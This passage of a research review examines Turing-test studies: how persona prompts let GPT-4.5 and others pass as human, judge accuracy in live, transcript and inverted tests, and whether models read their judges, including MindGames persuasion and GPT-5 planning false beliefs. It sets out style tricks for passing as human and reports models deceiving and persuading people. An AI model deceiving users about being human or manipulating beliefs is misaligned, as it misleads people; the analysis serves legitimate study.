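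This is an efficient way to find a prompt that works, but it makes the prompts harder to compare. GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the prompt, but the 6% comes from one win in 18 games, and the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 27%. A witness that had bad luck in its first games played few more, so the lowest scores are probably a little too low.

The witnesses also faced different judges. A GPT-4 witness called November passed in 31% of 446 games, while Dragon passed in 50% of 855. But most of Dragon's judges were playing for the first time, while most of November's had played before. In first games alone, November passed in 43% of 87 and Dragon in 51% of 709, a gap that could easily be chance. The prompt still made a difference. In first games reported by Jones and Bergen, six other GPT-4 witnesses together passed in about 47 of 152, or 31%, compared with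 Dragon's 51%.

They also ran two small experiments, each changing only one thing about a witness. One varied how many spelling and grammar errors the prompt asked for, and the other varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is. The character in the "TikTok" prompts had heard about the game on TikTok. Dragon used version 2 of that prompt, with some errors and a temperature of 1.

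| Prompt | What changed | Pass rates, with number of games |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sardonic, version 2 | errors | none 20% (90), few 24% (90) |
| TikTok, version 1 | errors | some 12% (16), many 39% (90) |
| TikTok, version 2 | errors | few 35% (57), some 50% (854) |
| Sardonic, version 1 | temperature | 0.2: 29% (35), 0.5: 35% (92), 1: 31% (446) |
| Sardonic, version 2 | temperature | 0.7: 23% (146), 1: 24% (90) |
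| TikTok, version 2 | temperature | 0.7: 30% (80), 1: 50% (854) |

More errors went with a higher pass rate in all three comparisons, but the evidence is fairly weak because the first difference is tiny and, in the other two, the witness with the lower pass rate played few games. The pass rate with "some" errors was 12% with one version of the TikTok prompt and 50% with the next, so the rest of the prompt must matter too. Temperature had no consistent effect. It made almost no difference with the sardonic prompts, and the 20-point gap with the TikTok prompt may partly reflect which judges each witness met.

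Jones and Bergen found it hard to say why any particular prompt worked. The small edit that produced Dragon worked, but similar edits to other prompts did not help.

Jones and Bergen chose the character for the three-party study in a pilot with visitors to their public website. Like Dragon, it wrote short messages, typed carelessly and knew little, but it had a quieter personality. Dragon was sassy, swore occasionally and teased the judge. They then tested the chosen character on new judges, so a lucky result in the pilot could not have inflated its final score.

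### How much did the character add?

The software assigned machines to judges at random, so the comparison between the two prompts is a proper experiment. It is much better evidence than the correlations between judges' questions and their verdicts.

| Model and judges | Persona prompt (games) | Minimal prompt (games) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5, students | 69% (107) | 28% (65) | 41 points |
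| GPT-4.5, Prolific | 76% (147) | 42% (76) | 33 points |
| LLaMa, students | 45% (108) | 26% (53) | 19 points |
| LLaMa, Prolific | 65% (139) | 47% (70) | 18 points |

The persona helped both models in both groups. With the minimal prompt, students could tell either model from a person, while Prolific workers did not do significantly better than chance against either.

GPT-4.5 gained about twice as much from the persona as LLaMa did. GPT-4.5 scored 36% and LLaMa 38% without the persona, but GPT-4.5 led by 17 points with it. Such a large difference in their gains would occur by chance less than one time in 50. GPT-4.5 therefore seems to have led because it played the part better, or because the part suited it better, rather than because it was more humanlike to begin with.

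With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly higher than ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, in either group. With the groups combined, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and ELIZA won 23%, which is probably a real difference. Adding the persona raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points, about three times its 13-point lead over ELIZA with the minimal prompt.

Success required both a good persona and a capable model. When Rahimov and colleagues gave a persona to a tiny version of Llama, its win rate in their three-party test rose from 7% to 29%, still far below half.

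*Who are you?* also says the San Diego results depended strongly on the prompt, but it supports this by comparing GPT-4.5's score of 73% with the best GPT-4 witness's 49.7%. Those scores come from different models and different kinds of test, so the comparison with the minimal prompt is much better evidence.

Comparing the persona prompt with the minimal prompt doesn't show which parts of the character mattered, because Jones and Bergen added the personality, the typing style and the lack of knowledge all at once. Asking for brevity wasn't enough by itself, since the minimal prompt also asked for very short messages. The comparison also doesn't show whether a model adjusts to the particular judge, because the researchers wrote the character before the conversations began.

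### Does an agreeable character do better?

In *AI-Driven Agents with Prompts Designed for High Agreeableness* (2024), León-Domínguez, Flores-Flores and colleagues in Mexico varied how agreeable a character was and kept the rest of it similar. They started from the prompt for Sierra, the witness that Jones and Bergen later edited into Dragon. They translated it into Spanish, added Mexican slang and local news, and gave each character the background of a well-off young person from Monterrey. They used nine items from a standard personality questionnaire to make one character agreeable, one neutral and one disagreeable. The prompt specified, for example, how considerate or quarrelsome each character was.

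Each of 102 students chatted with all three characters, all played by GPT-4o, for five minutes. A researcher in another room passed messages between the student and ChatGPT, typing out the replies by hand. The researchers repeated the instructions before every reply because in trials the model had drifted out of character as the conversation went on.

Students judged the disagreeable character human in 52% of chats, the neutral one in 57% and the agreeable one in 64%. The trend is in the direction the researchers predicted, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). When students had to name the most human of the three, 48% chose the agreeable character, 29% the disagreeable one and 23% the neutral one. The agreeable character's lead was statistically significant.

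The main result therefore doesn't fully support the claim in the paper's title that agreeableness makes an AI more likely to pass as human. The study also had no human witnesses, so we can't tell from the 64% how the agreeable character compared with real people. The paper compares that figure with the 66% and 67% that people had scored in San Diego, but the judges there spoke another language and also talked to real people.

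Agreeableness doesn't seem to be necessary for passing. The disagreeable character passed in about half its chats, and students named it the most human slightly more often than they named the neutral one. In *Human or Not?*, partners recognised rude people as human more often than polite ones. To explain their choice, some of the Mexican students cited slang, typing errors and swearing rather than the character's kindness. León-Domínguez and colleagues had adapted all three prompts from one that called for casual writing, and that casual style may have helped more than the trait they were studying.

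### Who did the deceiving?

Jones and Bergen studied what had fooled earlier judges and used it to write the persona, with help from their colleague Sydney Taylor. One could argue that they did the deceiving and the model only carried out their plan. Segersven and Henttonen argue that a researcher who writes the prompt becomes part of the machine's performance, which makes it hard to compare tests in different languages or communities.

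In the 2025 preprint, Jones and Bergen dismissed the question of who deserves the credit as "a distinction without a difference". They argued that ELIZA's performance also depends on the people who programmed it, and that developers could train a language model to behave the same way without the prompt. They added that language models can pass as human largely because prompts can adapt them so easily.

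Jones and Bergen are more cautious in the 2026 paper. They still maintain that a model can pass the test even if it needs a prompt, since without one it would identify itself as an AI. But they now call the failure with the minimal prompt significant. The model had plenty of useful information, including that it was in a Turing test, yet it could not easily work out how to seem human. They also acknowledge that their results may depend on this particular prompt.

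The later answer is better because the 73% shows only what GPT-4.5 could do with a strategy that people had developed for it, not that it could have found such a strategy itself. That distinction matters to anyone worried about a model that sets out to deceive people without human help.

The comparison with ELIZA is also limited, because GPT-4.5 contributed much more to its own performance. Weizenbaum wrote the stock replies that ELIZA fills in. The researchers gave GPT-4.5 a character and some facts, and the model generated the character's replies itself, including answers to questions they hadn't foreseen.

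### Can training replace the prompt?

The 2026 paper cites *HAL* (Hasan, Zhao and Hoque, 2026) to support the claim that developers could train the behaviour into a model. Hasan and colleagues began with 557 games from the San Diego three-party study and had GPT-5 guess which witness was human and explain why. They distilled 2,735 explanations into 32 conversational traits, such as using lower case or giving direct answers. GPT-5 then rated every witness on each trait from 1 to 5, and the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined the ratings into a single score for how human a conversation looked. A version with only 16 traits could tell people from machines 77% of the time.

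Brief, casual replies without over-explaining had the largest weight by far. Small typing errors and lower case also counted towards a human. Slang and playful humour counted slightly against, but many of the machines in these games had instructions to use slang and be a bit funny, which would explain the result. The traits overlap, so the individual weights are hard to interpret, but the weight for slang and humour fits the earlier finding that slang misled judges.

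Hasan and colleagues used the score to train seven open models. They generated conversations in which a model played a patient visiting a doctor, then paired higher-scoring conversations with lower-scoring ones about the same patient. They used direct preference optimisation to train the models to prefer the higher-scoring conversation in each pair. They examined the traits of only one trained model, Qwen2.5-14B, in detail, and its biggest change was towards brief and casual replies.

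To test the result, 69 people played a doctor and chatted with two chatbot patients side by side, then rated which seemed more human. In 326 comparisons, the trained Qwen model scored 61.8%, the untrained version 53.6% and GPT-4o-mini 34.3%. The score gives partial credit for ties and less certain choices. Each model took part in just over 200 comparisons, so the eight-point gain from training may be partly due to chance.

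The experiment suggests that developers can train some of the style into a model, but it doesn't show that training can replace a persona prompt. Every chatbot had a prompt describing the patient it was to play. Participants also compared chatbots only with each other and weren't deciding whether either one was a person. Even if training did replace the prompt, people would still have chosen how the model should be trained to behave.

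### A prompt written by the model

The Finnish test, in which ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own prompt, answers the objection about authorship more directly. Segersven and Henttonen gave the model only the description of the experiment that the human players received, and added only the instruction about answer length to its prompt.

Judges did no better than chance, so a model can apparently write an effective persona prompt itself. Its prompt called for everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, much like the advice the San Diego researchers had drawn from transcripts. The 2026 paper's conclusion that models can't easily infer what seems human may therefore no longer hold for newer models.

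However, the test had only 36 games, and the model had help matching the length of the human's answers. ChatGPT 5.2 also had a chance to plan, whereas GPT-4.5 with the minimal prompt had to start chatting straight away. It isn't clear whether the newer model, the planning or the matched length made the difference. Also running ChatGPT 5.2 with the San Diego minimal prompt would have helped to separate these effects, but Segersven and Henttonen tested only the prompt the model had written.

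## Do judges do better by asking questions than by reading a transcript?

In a live test, the same person questions the witness and decides whether it is human. Researchers have also run displaced tests, in which people who took no part in the conversation read the transcript and make the same decision. These readers see the same words as the live judge but can't follow up on a suspicious answer, so comparing the two groups shows roughly how much asking the questions helps.

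In an inverted test, a machine is the judge. Stuart Watt proposed this version in 1996 to test what he called naive psychology, the everyday ability to recognise a mind in others. A machine can do well as a witness by copying how people write, but to judge, it has to pick out the features of a conversation that distinguish people from machines.

### People who read someone else's game

*GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, which the San Diego researchers released in July 2024, combined both versions. Live judges had been right in 64.8% of games. People who read transcripts were right 48.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. GPT-4 as a judge was right 36.4% of the time, and GPT-3.5 was right 31.4% of the time. The human readers judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human 78% of the time, but judged real people to be human only 58.2% of the time.

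(One passage in the paper gives 58.2% as the readers' overall accuracy. That looks like a slip, because the follow-up study puts the gap between live judges and readers at 16.2 points, which matches 48.6%.)

The gap is weaker evidence for live questioning than it seems, because the live judges and the readers came from different populations. The readers may have been worse at the task for reasons unrelated to asking questions.

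In 2025, Rathi and colleagues repeated the comparison within one population. They used the undergraduate games with GPT-4o and recruited 50 more participants from the same pool to read 50 transcripts each. They ran half the live games, then half the readings, then the remaining games and readings, so that both groups took part at about the same time.

| Judge | 2024 study | 2025 study |
| --- | --- | --- |
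| People questioning the witness live | 64.8% | 64% |
| People reading transcripts | 48.6% | 60% |
| GPT-4o reading transcripts | not tested | 49% |
| GPT-4 reading transcripts | 36.4% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 reading transcripts | 31.4% | not tested |

The gap between live judges and readers shrank from 16 points to four, and the remaining gap is not statistically significant. The result is consistent with live judges being anywhere from about 5 points worse to about 13 points better, so asking questions may still help somewhat. But the difference in populations probably explains part of the earlier gap.

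Another sign of this is that readers agreed with the live judge's verdict 68% of the time in the 2025 study but only 55% in the earlier one. Students probably share ideas about how people and chatbots write, but readers of the same transcript still disagreed with each other about a third of the time.

Readers were about as good as live judges at recognising people (73% against 71%) but worse at recognising machines (53% against 60%). They judged the persona witness to be human 84% of the time, significantly more often than they did real people. Live judges also took it for human more often than they did real people, but that difference could have been due to chance. The readers gave about four times as many verdicts, which makes a real difference easier to detect.

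A machine can therefore fool both the person talking to it and people who only read the conversation. Rathi and colleagues point out that this matters on public forums, where far more people read an exchange than take part in it. The readers still identified ELIZA as a machine 88% of the time, so they weren't simply assuming that every speaker was human.

### Readers inherit someone else's questions

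Questioning could still be useful despite the small gap between live judges and transcript readers. Readers in the displaced test saw the questions a suspicious live judge had asked to expose a machine, along with the replies. The test therefore compares asking questions with reading someone else's, and neither group judged a conversation without questioning.

Relying on another judge's questions can also put a reader at a disadvantage. The reader can't test a theory about the witness that the original judge never thought of, and may not know enough to judge the answers. In one of the San Diego games, the judge asked where the witness liked to hike, and the witness named two local trails. A judge who knows the area can tell whether that is a natural answer, but a reader from elsewhere may not be able to. This may be another reason why readers did better when they came from the same population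 as the judges.

The live judges could also see how long each reply took, and taking part may have kept them more attentive. But they had to think of questions and type them under a time limit, whereas readers only had to read. The four-point gap is the net effect of all these differences.

Rathi and colleagues suggest that live judges may not have known which questions to ask. That would fit the three-party study, in which few judges tried the approaches that were associated with correct verdicts. Alternatively, the models may have been good enough to answer most questions convincingly. Researchers could separate these explanations by having some live judges choose their own questions and others use a list written by a skilled interrogator, but neither study did this.

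### Conversations without an interrogator

In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), participants read online discussions but could not ask questions, and nobody in the discussions was trying to find out who was a machine. Participants saw a real discussion from the forum site Reddit side by side with an artificial one and tried to pick the human one. Two language models, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, wrote the artificial discussions about the same posts as the real ones, matching their length and structure.

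The 203 participants who passed the attention checks made 1,205 choices, and 61% were correct. They were right 66% of the time when GPT-4o had written the artificial discussion and 56% of the time when Llama had. The researchers told the models to behave like Reddit users but didn't give them specific characters to play.

Longer discussions were not reliably easier to judge. Accuracy was highest with eight comments and close to chance with sixteen, perhaps because people lost concentration. However, only accuracy with eight comments differed significantly from accuracy with one.

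The participants who did best mostly relied on style, such as an overly formal tone and a lack of sarcasm or humour. Some also complained that the artificial comments were too long, although the models were told to match the word counts of the real ones. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect that the models put less information into the same number of words.

In the live three-party test, judges were right in 79% of games against GPT-4o with a minimal prompt, compared with 66% for the Reddit discussions. This is only weak evidence that questioning helps, because a forum thread is very different from a private chat, and the judges and prompts also differed.

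Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran both kinds of test in one project, published as *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026. Their readers judged chats between two people, two machines or one of each. The people chatting didn't know whether their partner was a machine. Readers correctly identified 66% of the human contributions and 47% of the machine ones, so more than half of the machine contributions passed as human. The average of the two rates was about 57%.

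*Человечество провалило тест Тьюринга. Причём машины оказались умнее судей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study, describes a mobile app that let judges put their own questions to a person and to GPT-3.5. The judges were right every time, but this live part of the study had only ten chats. They asked about family, feelings and personal experience, and sometimes recognized GPT-3.5 by its typical chatbot refusals. Typing speed and message length also helped. A second experiment, with 28 people and 188 tests, used Llama 3 70B with its safety restrictions turned off, and the judges made some mistakes.

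Ten correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%. The score also probably depended on the witness being poorly disguised, since GPT-3.5 had passed in half of its games on Prolific when it had a good persona prompt. Live judges can clearly exploit a chatbot's refusals by asking something that provokes one, but they lose that advantage if the model stays in character.

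The best evidence on untrained people judging short chats is the comparison within one student population, which suggests that reading a good interrogation is nearly as useful as conducting one. A displaced test is a reasonable and much cheaper substitute for a live test if the transcripts come from judges who were trying to catch a machine. There is less reason to think transcripts of ordinary conversations would work as well. Hager and colleagues say that the judges' probing in their own benchmark may have left more clues in the transcripts than a conversation between unsuspecting people would contain.

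### Machines that read transcripts

GPT-4o's 49% accuracy in the 2025 study understates how well it told people from machines. It called 81% of witnesses human, although 64% of the games had a machine witness, so it was right about 92% of the people but only 25% of the machines.

The published accuracies give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.81 for live judges, 0.69 for human readers and 0.73 for GPT-4o. Rathi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is less sensitive than people to the difference between humans and machines, but these figures suggest that its main problem was answering "human" too often. The estimate for GPT-4o is less certain than the others because it depends more on the assumption that impressions follow a bell curve. Averaging accuracy on people and accuracy on machines gives 59% for GPT-4o and 63% for the human readers.

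GPT-4o was more likely than people to cite politeness and perfect grammar as signs of an AI, and informality and humour as signs of a human. The persona prompt told the AI witness, a version of the same model, to write informally and make mistakes. GPT-4o judged that witness human 95% of the time, more often than people did.

In *Inverse Turing Bench*, the benchmark built from the three-party games, the machine judge sees both transcripts from a game and has to pick the human, which removes the effect of such a habit. The detector GPTZero scored highest, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

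| Judge | All games | Without a persona prompt | With a persona prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Live human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

Both models identified ELIZA every time. Against witnesses with a persona, they did only moderately better than chance, while people did worse than chance. Older and smaller models scored much lower, with GPT-4 at 48% and GPT-3.5 at 40%. GPT-3.5 was wrong more often than right even though a bias towards answering "human" couldn't lower its score. Letting a model reason for longer made little consistent difference. Claude Opus 4.6 gained less than half a point at its maximum reasoning setting, and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about five.

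These scores strengthen the case that judges are limited more by what they know than by whether they can ask questions. The live judges chose every question in these games, but Claude Opus 4.6 was right far more often from reading the transcripts alone. As with GPTZero, though, these models are newer than the witnesses and may have been trained on similar text. Hager and colleagues say it is still untested whether newer models are as good at detecting models of their own time.

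It isn't known exactly which cues the models used. Hager and colleagues analysed the errors in more detail but withheld the results, because publishing the cues would make it easier to tune models to the benchmark. The large drop with persona prompts suggests that the models, like people, relied on what the witness said and how it came across.

Watt would not have counted a very high score as a pass, because he wanted a machine judge to make the same mistakes as people and miss any machine that could fool a human judge. GPT-4o agreed with human verdicts less often than people agreed with each other, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better than people where people were most often fooled. GPTZero reached its 89% without any model of minds, so the inverted test is doubtful as a measure of theory of mind. This also limits what we can infer from poor judging about whether a witness models its judge.

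### Chatbots that asked their own questions

*When machines judge humanness*, a study by researchers at Paris Cité University in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, describes a live inverted Turing test, in which chatbots were the judges. Each chatbot could ask a hidden participant up to ten questions before giving a verdict. News outlets reported in October 2026 that the seven chatbots had caught only three AI participants in 98 tests (Agarwal, 2026, *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*). The judges included ChatGPT 4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have more capable successors.

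The paper's abstract gives a total of 238 tests rather than 98. The figures are consistent if the 98 are the tests with AI participants. The human participants were 20 members of the research group, according to the German news report *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test* (Müller, 2026). If each of the seven chatbots questioned each person once, there were 140 tests with humans, which leaves 98 with AI participants. Those 98 would be two tests for each of the 49 pairings of a chatbot judge with a chatbot participant, one for each of the researchers' two prompts.

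The judges caught 3 of 49 AI participants (6.1%) when the prompt contained only minimal instructions to hide being an AI and write like a human. They caught none with a more detailed prompt. Much like the San Diego personas, it included instructions to keep a consistent personality, give short and varied answers, and make occasional small mistakes.

The chatbots also gave each participant a probability of being human, and these averaged 88% for AI participants and 78% for people. A tendency to call nearly everyone human, which GPT-4o had shown, would make a judge miss nearly every machine, but it wouldn't explain why the machines were rated higher than the people. The people all came from a single research group, though, and may not write like people in general.

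Being free to ask questions evidently didn't stop these judges from being fooled. They asked mostly about emotions, memories and behaviour, and most often based their verdicts on whether the personality and emotions seemed authentic. Language models can write fluently about all of these. Müller reports that when the judges did catch an AI, the main clue was how structured and uniform its answers were.

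Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on the benchmark without asking questions, but it is a newer model and had a real person's transcript for comparison. To measure how much asking questions helps a model judge, researchers could have one copy of a model question witnesses live and another copy read the transcripts.

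## Do the results show that a model reads its judge during the conversation?

The win rates don't show that a model reads its judge during the conversation. GPT-4.5 may have beaten real people in 73% of games by working out what each judge expected, or by behaving much the same way with everyone. A machine's success has three possible explanations, and more than one may apply.

A machine may pass as human because it writes in a fixed style that happens to suit most judges. It may also pass because the model, or the person who wrote its prompt, has general knowledge of what people usually expect of humans and machines. Unlike a fixed style, such knowledge can guide replies to questions nobody planned for. A third possibility is real-time judge modelling, in which the model works out what this particular judge expects or suspects and chooses its replies accordingly.

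The explanations predict different results if researchers change the test.

| Change to the test | Fixed style | General knowledge | Real-time judge modelling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges have unusual expectations | machine wins less | machine wins less | machine recovers once a judge reveals them |
| Model is told only the goal | machine wins less | depends on whether the model has the knowledge or only the prompt did | machine improves as it learns about the judge |
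| Someone else judges the same replies | no change | no change | machine wins less |
| Conversations are longer | no gain for the machine | no gain for the machine | machine gains, unless the judge learns faster |

### What the Turing tests suggest

ELIZA doesn't model the person it is talking to, yet it won nearly a quarter of its five-minute games, partly because some judges thought no AI would be so unhelpful. A single win is therefore no evidence that a machine understood its judge. But ELIZA lost most of its games, so such accidental wins can't explain GPT-4.5's success.

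The persona prompt is a better candidate. The people who wrote it had studied earlier judges' verdicts, so it gave the model general knowledge of what judges look for, mostly as a fixed style. It also left the model little room to adjust that style. A model that follows the prompt's punctuation rules will punctuate the same way even for a judge who finds it suspicious.

The character's details weren't chosen to suit the judge either. Jones and Bergen's software drew a name at random from the 100 most common male and female names in the US. For games on Prolific, it also drew a city at random, favouring places that sent the website many visitors and where people were likely to be awake. Before every message, it added the current time and the time remaining to the prompt, so a model that stated how long was left was repeating information from its instructions.

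The games with the minimal prompt are better evidence of whether a model reads its judge, because that prompt gave the model a goal and let it choose its own manner. A model that was good at reading judges could have noticed their suspicions and changed how it wrote. GPT-4.5 won only 36% of these games. Bergen said in UC San Diego's announcement that models may be less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like" than to do it.

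That result is evidence against GPT-4.5 modelling its judges effectively, but it doesn't show that the model inferred nothing about them. It may have detected that a judge was suspicious but failed to work out what to change. It also had only a few messages from each judge.

With the persona prompt, GPT-4o fooled people who read transcripts of the undergraduate games at least as often as it fooled the live judges it was replying to. If it had succeeded by fitting its replies to each judge, the readers should have been harder to fool. However, the readers were students from the same university and probably had similar expectations. They also saw the live judge's questions, so a reply that suited that judge may have looked natural to them too.

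Longer games didn't clearly help the machines. LLaMa's win rate on Prolific was, if anything, lower in 15-minute games than in five-minute ones. A model that learned about its judge should have had more to use in the longer games, but the judge also had more time to learn about the model, so this is weak evidence that models don't read their judges.

However, a fixed script could not have produced these conversations. In the 15-minute games, most of which GPT-5 won, it had to give fitting answers to questions that the prompt's writers hadn't foreseen and stay consistent with what it had already said.

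A reply can suit the question without being tailored to the person who asked it. If a judge mentions being a nurse and the witness later asks about night shifts, the witness has used the earlier conversation and some knowledge of nursing. It hasn't necessarily worked out what the nurse thinks a machine would say. A language model can follow a fixed style in new words each time, which is much more flexible than following a script but no more tailored to the judge.

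Jones and Bergen argue that "cheap tricks" of grammar and vocabulary can't fully explain why the models passed. To pass a three-party test, a machine must seem more human than about half of the people it competes with, so avoiding obvious signs of a machine isn't enough. This is a good argument against crude tricks, but a well-chosen style could still explain most of the models' success. Unlike the human witnesses, GPT-4.5 was following a description of a typical person that researchers had based on earlier verdicts.

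The judges' confidence fits this account, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. More confident judges were more often right against ELIZA but more often wrong against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt. This would happen if many judges had a similar idea of how a person types and GPT-4.5 matched it, or if GPT-4.5 matched a different idea for each judge.

Most judges faced the same character twice, played once by GPT-4.5 and once by LLaMa, and weren't significantly better at spotting the AI the second time. This is only weak evidence against a fixed style, because judges didn't learn who had been human until the end of the study and so had little reason to treat a familiar character as a sign of AI.

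GPT-4.5's lead over LLaMa with the same prompt could come from reading the judge or from better acting, and the experiment does not distinguish between them.

### One exchange, reply by reply

Turing's 1950 paper contains a short imagined exchange that shows how little a convincing witness may need to know about its judge.

The judge first asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. A witness could give this reply just by playing a person with ordinary talents, and almost any judge would accept it.

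The witness next answers an addition problem slowly and wrongly. This takes general knowledge that people add slowly and make mistakes, and that judges expect machines to do neither. The San Diego prompt gave the model some knowledge of this kind by telling it not to seem to know too much.

The judge then asks whether the witness plays chess, and the witness says yes. Either answer would be believable, so the reply only has to fit the persona.

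Finally, the judge describes a chess position in which the witness has a king and a rook against a lone king. After 15 seconds, the witness gives the move that ends the game. To answer this way, the witness needs to know chess and to know that a person would take a moment to picture the board.

The witness could give any of the four replies without forming a model of this particular judge. The wrong sum comes closest to requiring one, because the witness makes the mistake to exploit what the judge believes about machines, but most judges in 1950 would have shared that belief.

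The sum would test whether the witness models its judge if the judge had said something that changed the best answer. For example, if the judge had remarked earlier that chatbots now get sums wrong on purpose, it would be safer to give the right total, or to say that nobody does such sums in their head. A witness that changed its answer because of the remark would be using what it had learned about this judge, while one that still gave the wrong total would be following a general rule about judges.

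### Games in which the right message depends on the partner

Ordinary Turing tests don't create such moments deliberately, but a persuasion game called MindGames does. Moore, Cooper and colleagues, including Cameron Jones, designed it for *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025). By "planning theory of mind" they mean using an understanding of someone's beliefs and wishes to plan how to change what that person does.

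In MindGames, a persuader tries to get a partner, called the target, to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the target doesn't know four of them and has its own likes and dislikes.

In one example, the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A, but the target, who dislikes fast development, starts out preferring C. If the persuader reveals that A slows development and C speeds it up, the target switches to A. But if the persuader also reveals that B slows development and increases public trust, which the target likes, the target chooses B. The persuader therefore has to reveal the facts about A and C and withhold the two about B. Which facts to reveal depends on what the target knows and wants.

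The target was a simple program that always chose the best proposal given its knowledge and preferences. It answered questions about both honestly but volunteered nothing. In one version of the game, the persuader could see the target's knowledge and preferences. In the other, they were hidden, so the persuader had to ask about them.

A persuader who reveals facts at random rarely succeeds. With n random facts, possibly including repeats, the chance of avoiding both harmful facts is (7/9)ⁿ. Given that, the chance of including both useful ones is 1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ. The chance of success is the product of the two, which peaks at 7.5% when n is 6. The researchers used a more generous baseline of 10%.

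When players couldn't see what the target thought, people succeeded in 29% of about 200 games. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, succeeded 11 percentage points less often and wasn't significantly above the baseline. When players could see what the target thought, o1-preview succeeded in 78% of games and people in 22%. So the model was very good at choosing what to say once it knew what the target thought, but poor at finding that out.

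The main reason was that it seldom asked questions. People asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, and no language model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview revealed 2.3 facts on average, while people revealed 0.5. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% after three and 29% after eight. The models did about equally well whether they sent one message or several, though one would expect them to improve with more messages if they were learning about their partner.

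Instructions changed this. When the researchers showed o1-preview an example of a successful game, it succeeded in 60% of 20 games. When they made it choose on every turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it succeeded in 80%. The samples are small, but the pattern resembles the effect of the persona prompt in that the model could carry out an approach it didn't find by itself.

### Can a model persuade people without reading them?

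*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, a follow-up by Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), tested OpenAI's newer o3 on human targets instead of the program. In one experiment, the targets received a set of likes and dislikes and earned a bonus for choosing according to them. In another, they used their own opinions.

| Persuader and target | Target's mind hidden | Target's mind revealed |
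| --- | --- | --- |
| People, program | 29% | 22% |
| o3, program | 6% | 65% |
| People, human with assigned preferences | 34% | 35% |
| o3, human with assigned preferences | 51% | 66% |
| People, human with own opinions | 37% | 54% |
| o3, human with own opinions | 43% | 94% |

Against the program, o3 failed almost completely when it had to discover the target's knowledge and preferences. Against human targets with assigned preferences, it succeeded in about half of its games, even though it asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game about what they knew or wanted. When this information was hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders wasn't statistically significant in either experiment with human targets. The researchers kept fewer than half of the games in these two experiments, and the 94% comes from only 18 games.

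The 7.5% baseline is too low for human targets, because it assumes a partner who reasons exactly like the program. A person who picked among the three proposals at random would choose the persuader's favourite a third of the time. By that standard, o3's 51% is still better than chance, but the human persuaders' 34% is about what chance would produce.

Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen if it had read the facts disclosed in the conversations with human targets. With hidden minds and assigned preferences, o3 would have persuaded it in only 2% of those games. This calculation resembles showing one judge the replies written for another. The result suggests that o3 persuaded people through something other than its exact choice of facts, such as rhetoric or a general willingness to cooperate.

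However, the calculation can't show that o3 was unable to model its partner. Human persuaders would also have succeeded in only 2% of their games, even though people had shown against the real program that they could model a partner. They seem to have stopped trying when their partner was a person. The program was also harder to persuade, because it kept its original choice whenever two proposals looked equally good, while people often switched. In 19% of games, the human target made a better choice than the program would have made, and human targets never made a worse one.

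MindGames therefore shows that a model can influence people without finding out much about them. Judges are people too, so there is less need to explain Turing test results by supposing that the model reads its judge during the conversation. But o3's failure against the program doesn't prove that a model can't read a judge, because a judge's choice of questions reveals a good deal, while the program volunteered nothing. Moore and colleagues add that o3 may have failed because of poor planning or memory, or because it is used to more cooperative partners.

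Newer evidence suggests that models have become better at part of the task. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked six models to create particular beliefs in simulated characters by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, a model could make a character wrongly believe that a clock is in the cupboard by letting the character see it there, sending the character out and then moving the clock.

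GPT-5 succeeded in 350 of 440 tasks that involved false beliefs (80%), compared with 209 (48%) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and was the only model to beat the human participants. In 74 of its successes, GPT-5 had failed a matching test that only asked what the characters believed, which reverses the usual pattern of answering such questions correctly but failing to act on the answers.

These characters did whatever the model told them and had no hidden views to discover, so the task is closer to the version of MindGames that reveals the target's mind, in which models had already beaten people. GPT-5's result is good evidence that a model can plan a deception around what someone will see and infer, but only weak evidence that it can work out a stranger's suspicions from a few messages.

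Better scores on written stories don't settle whether a model reads its judge either. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) took four techniques that raise such scores and applied them to GPT-4o and a small Llama model. None brought a statistically significant improvement in simulated conversations about mathematics, coding and editing. Some made GPT-4o better at emotional support, but the gains were often too small for the 100 people in a user study to notice.

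### Do models keep an internal picture of the user?

A model could infer things about its judge without saying so, so some researchers look inside the model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines a "user model" as the inferences a language model makes about the user during their interaction. In a small test, the researchers had a user mention lifting heavy weights at the gym and then ask for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about the user. The model had to state its guesses about the user, such as their gender, and the researchers could trace which parts of the network were involved.

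A more common method is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something about the user from the numbers inside the model. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes for LLaMa2Chat, an early Llama chatbot. The researchers added "I think the age of this user is" to a conversation, replacing "age" for other attributes, and recorded 5,120 numbers from inside the model at that point. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

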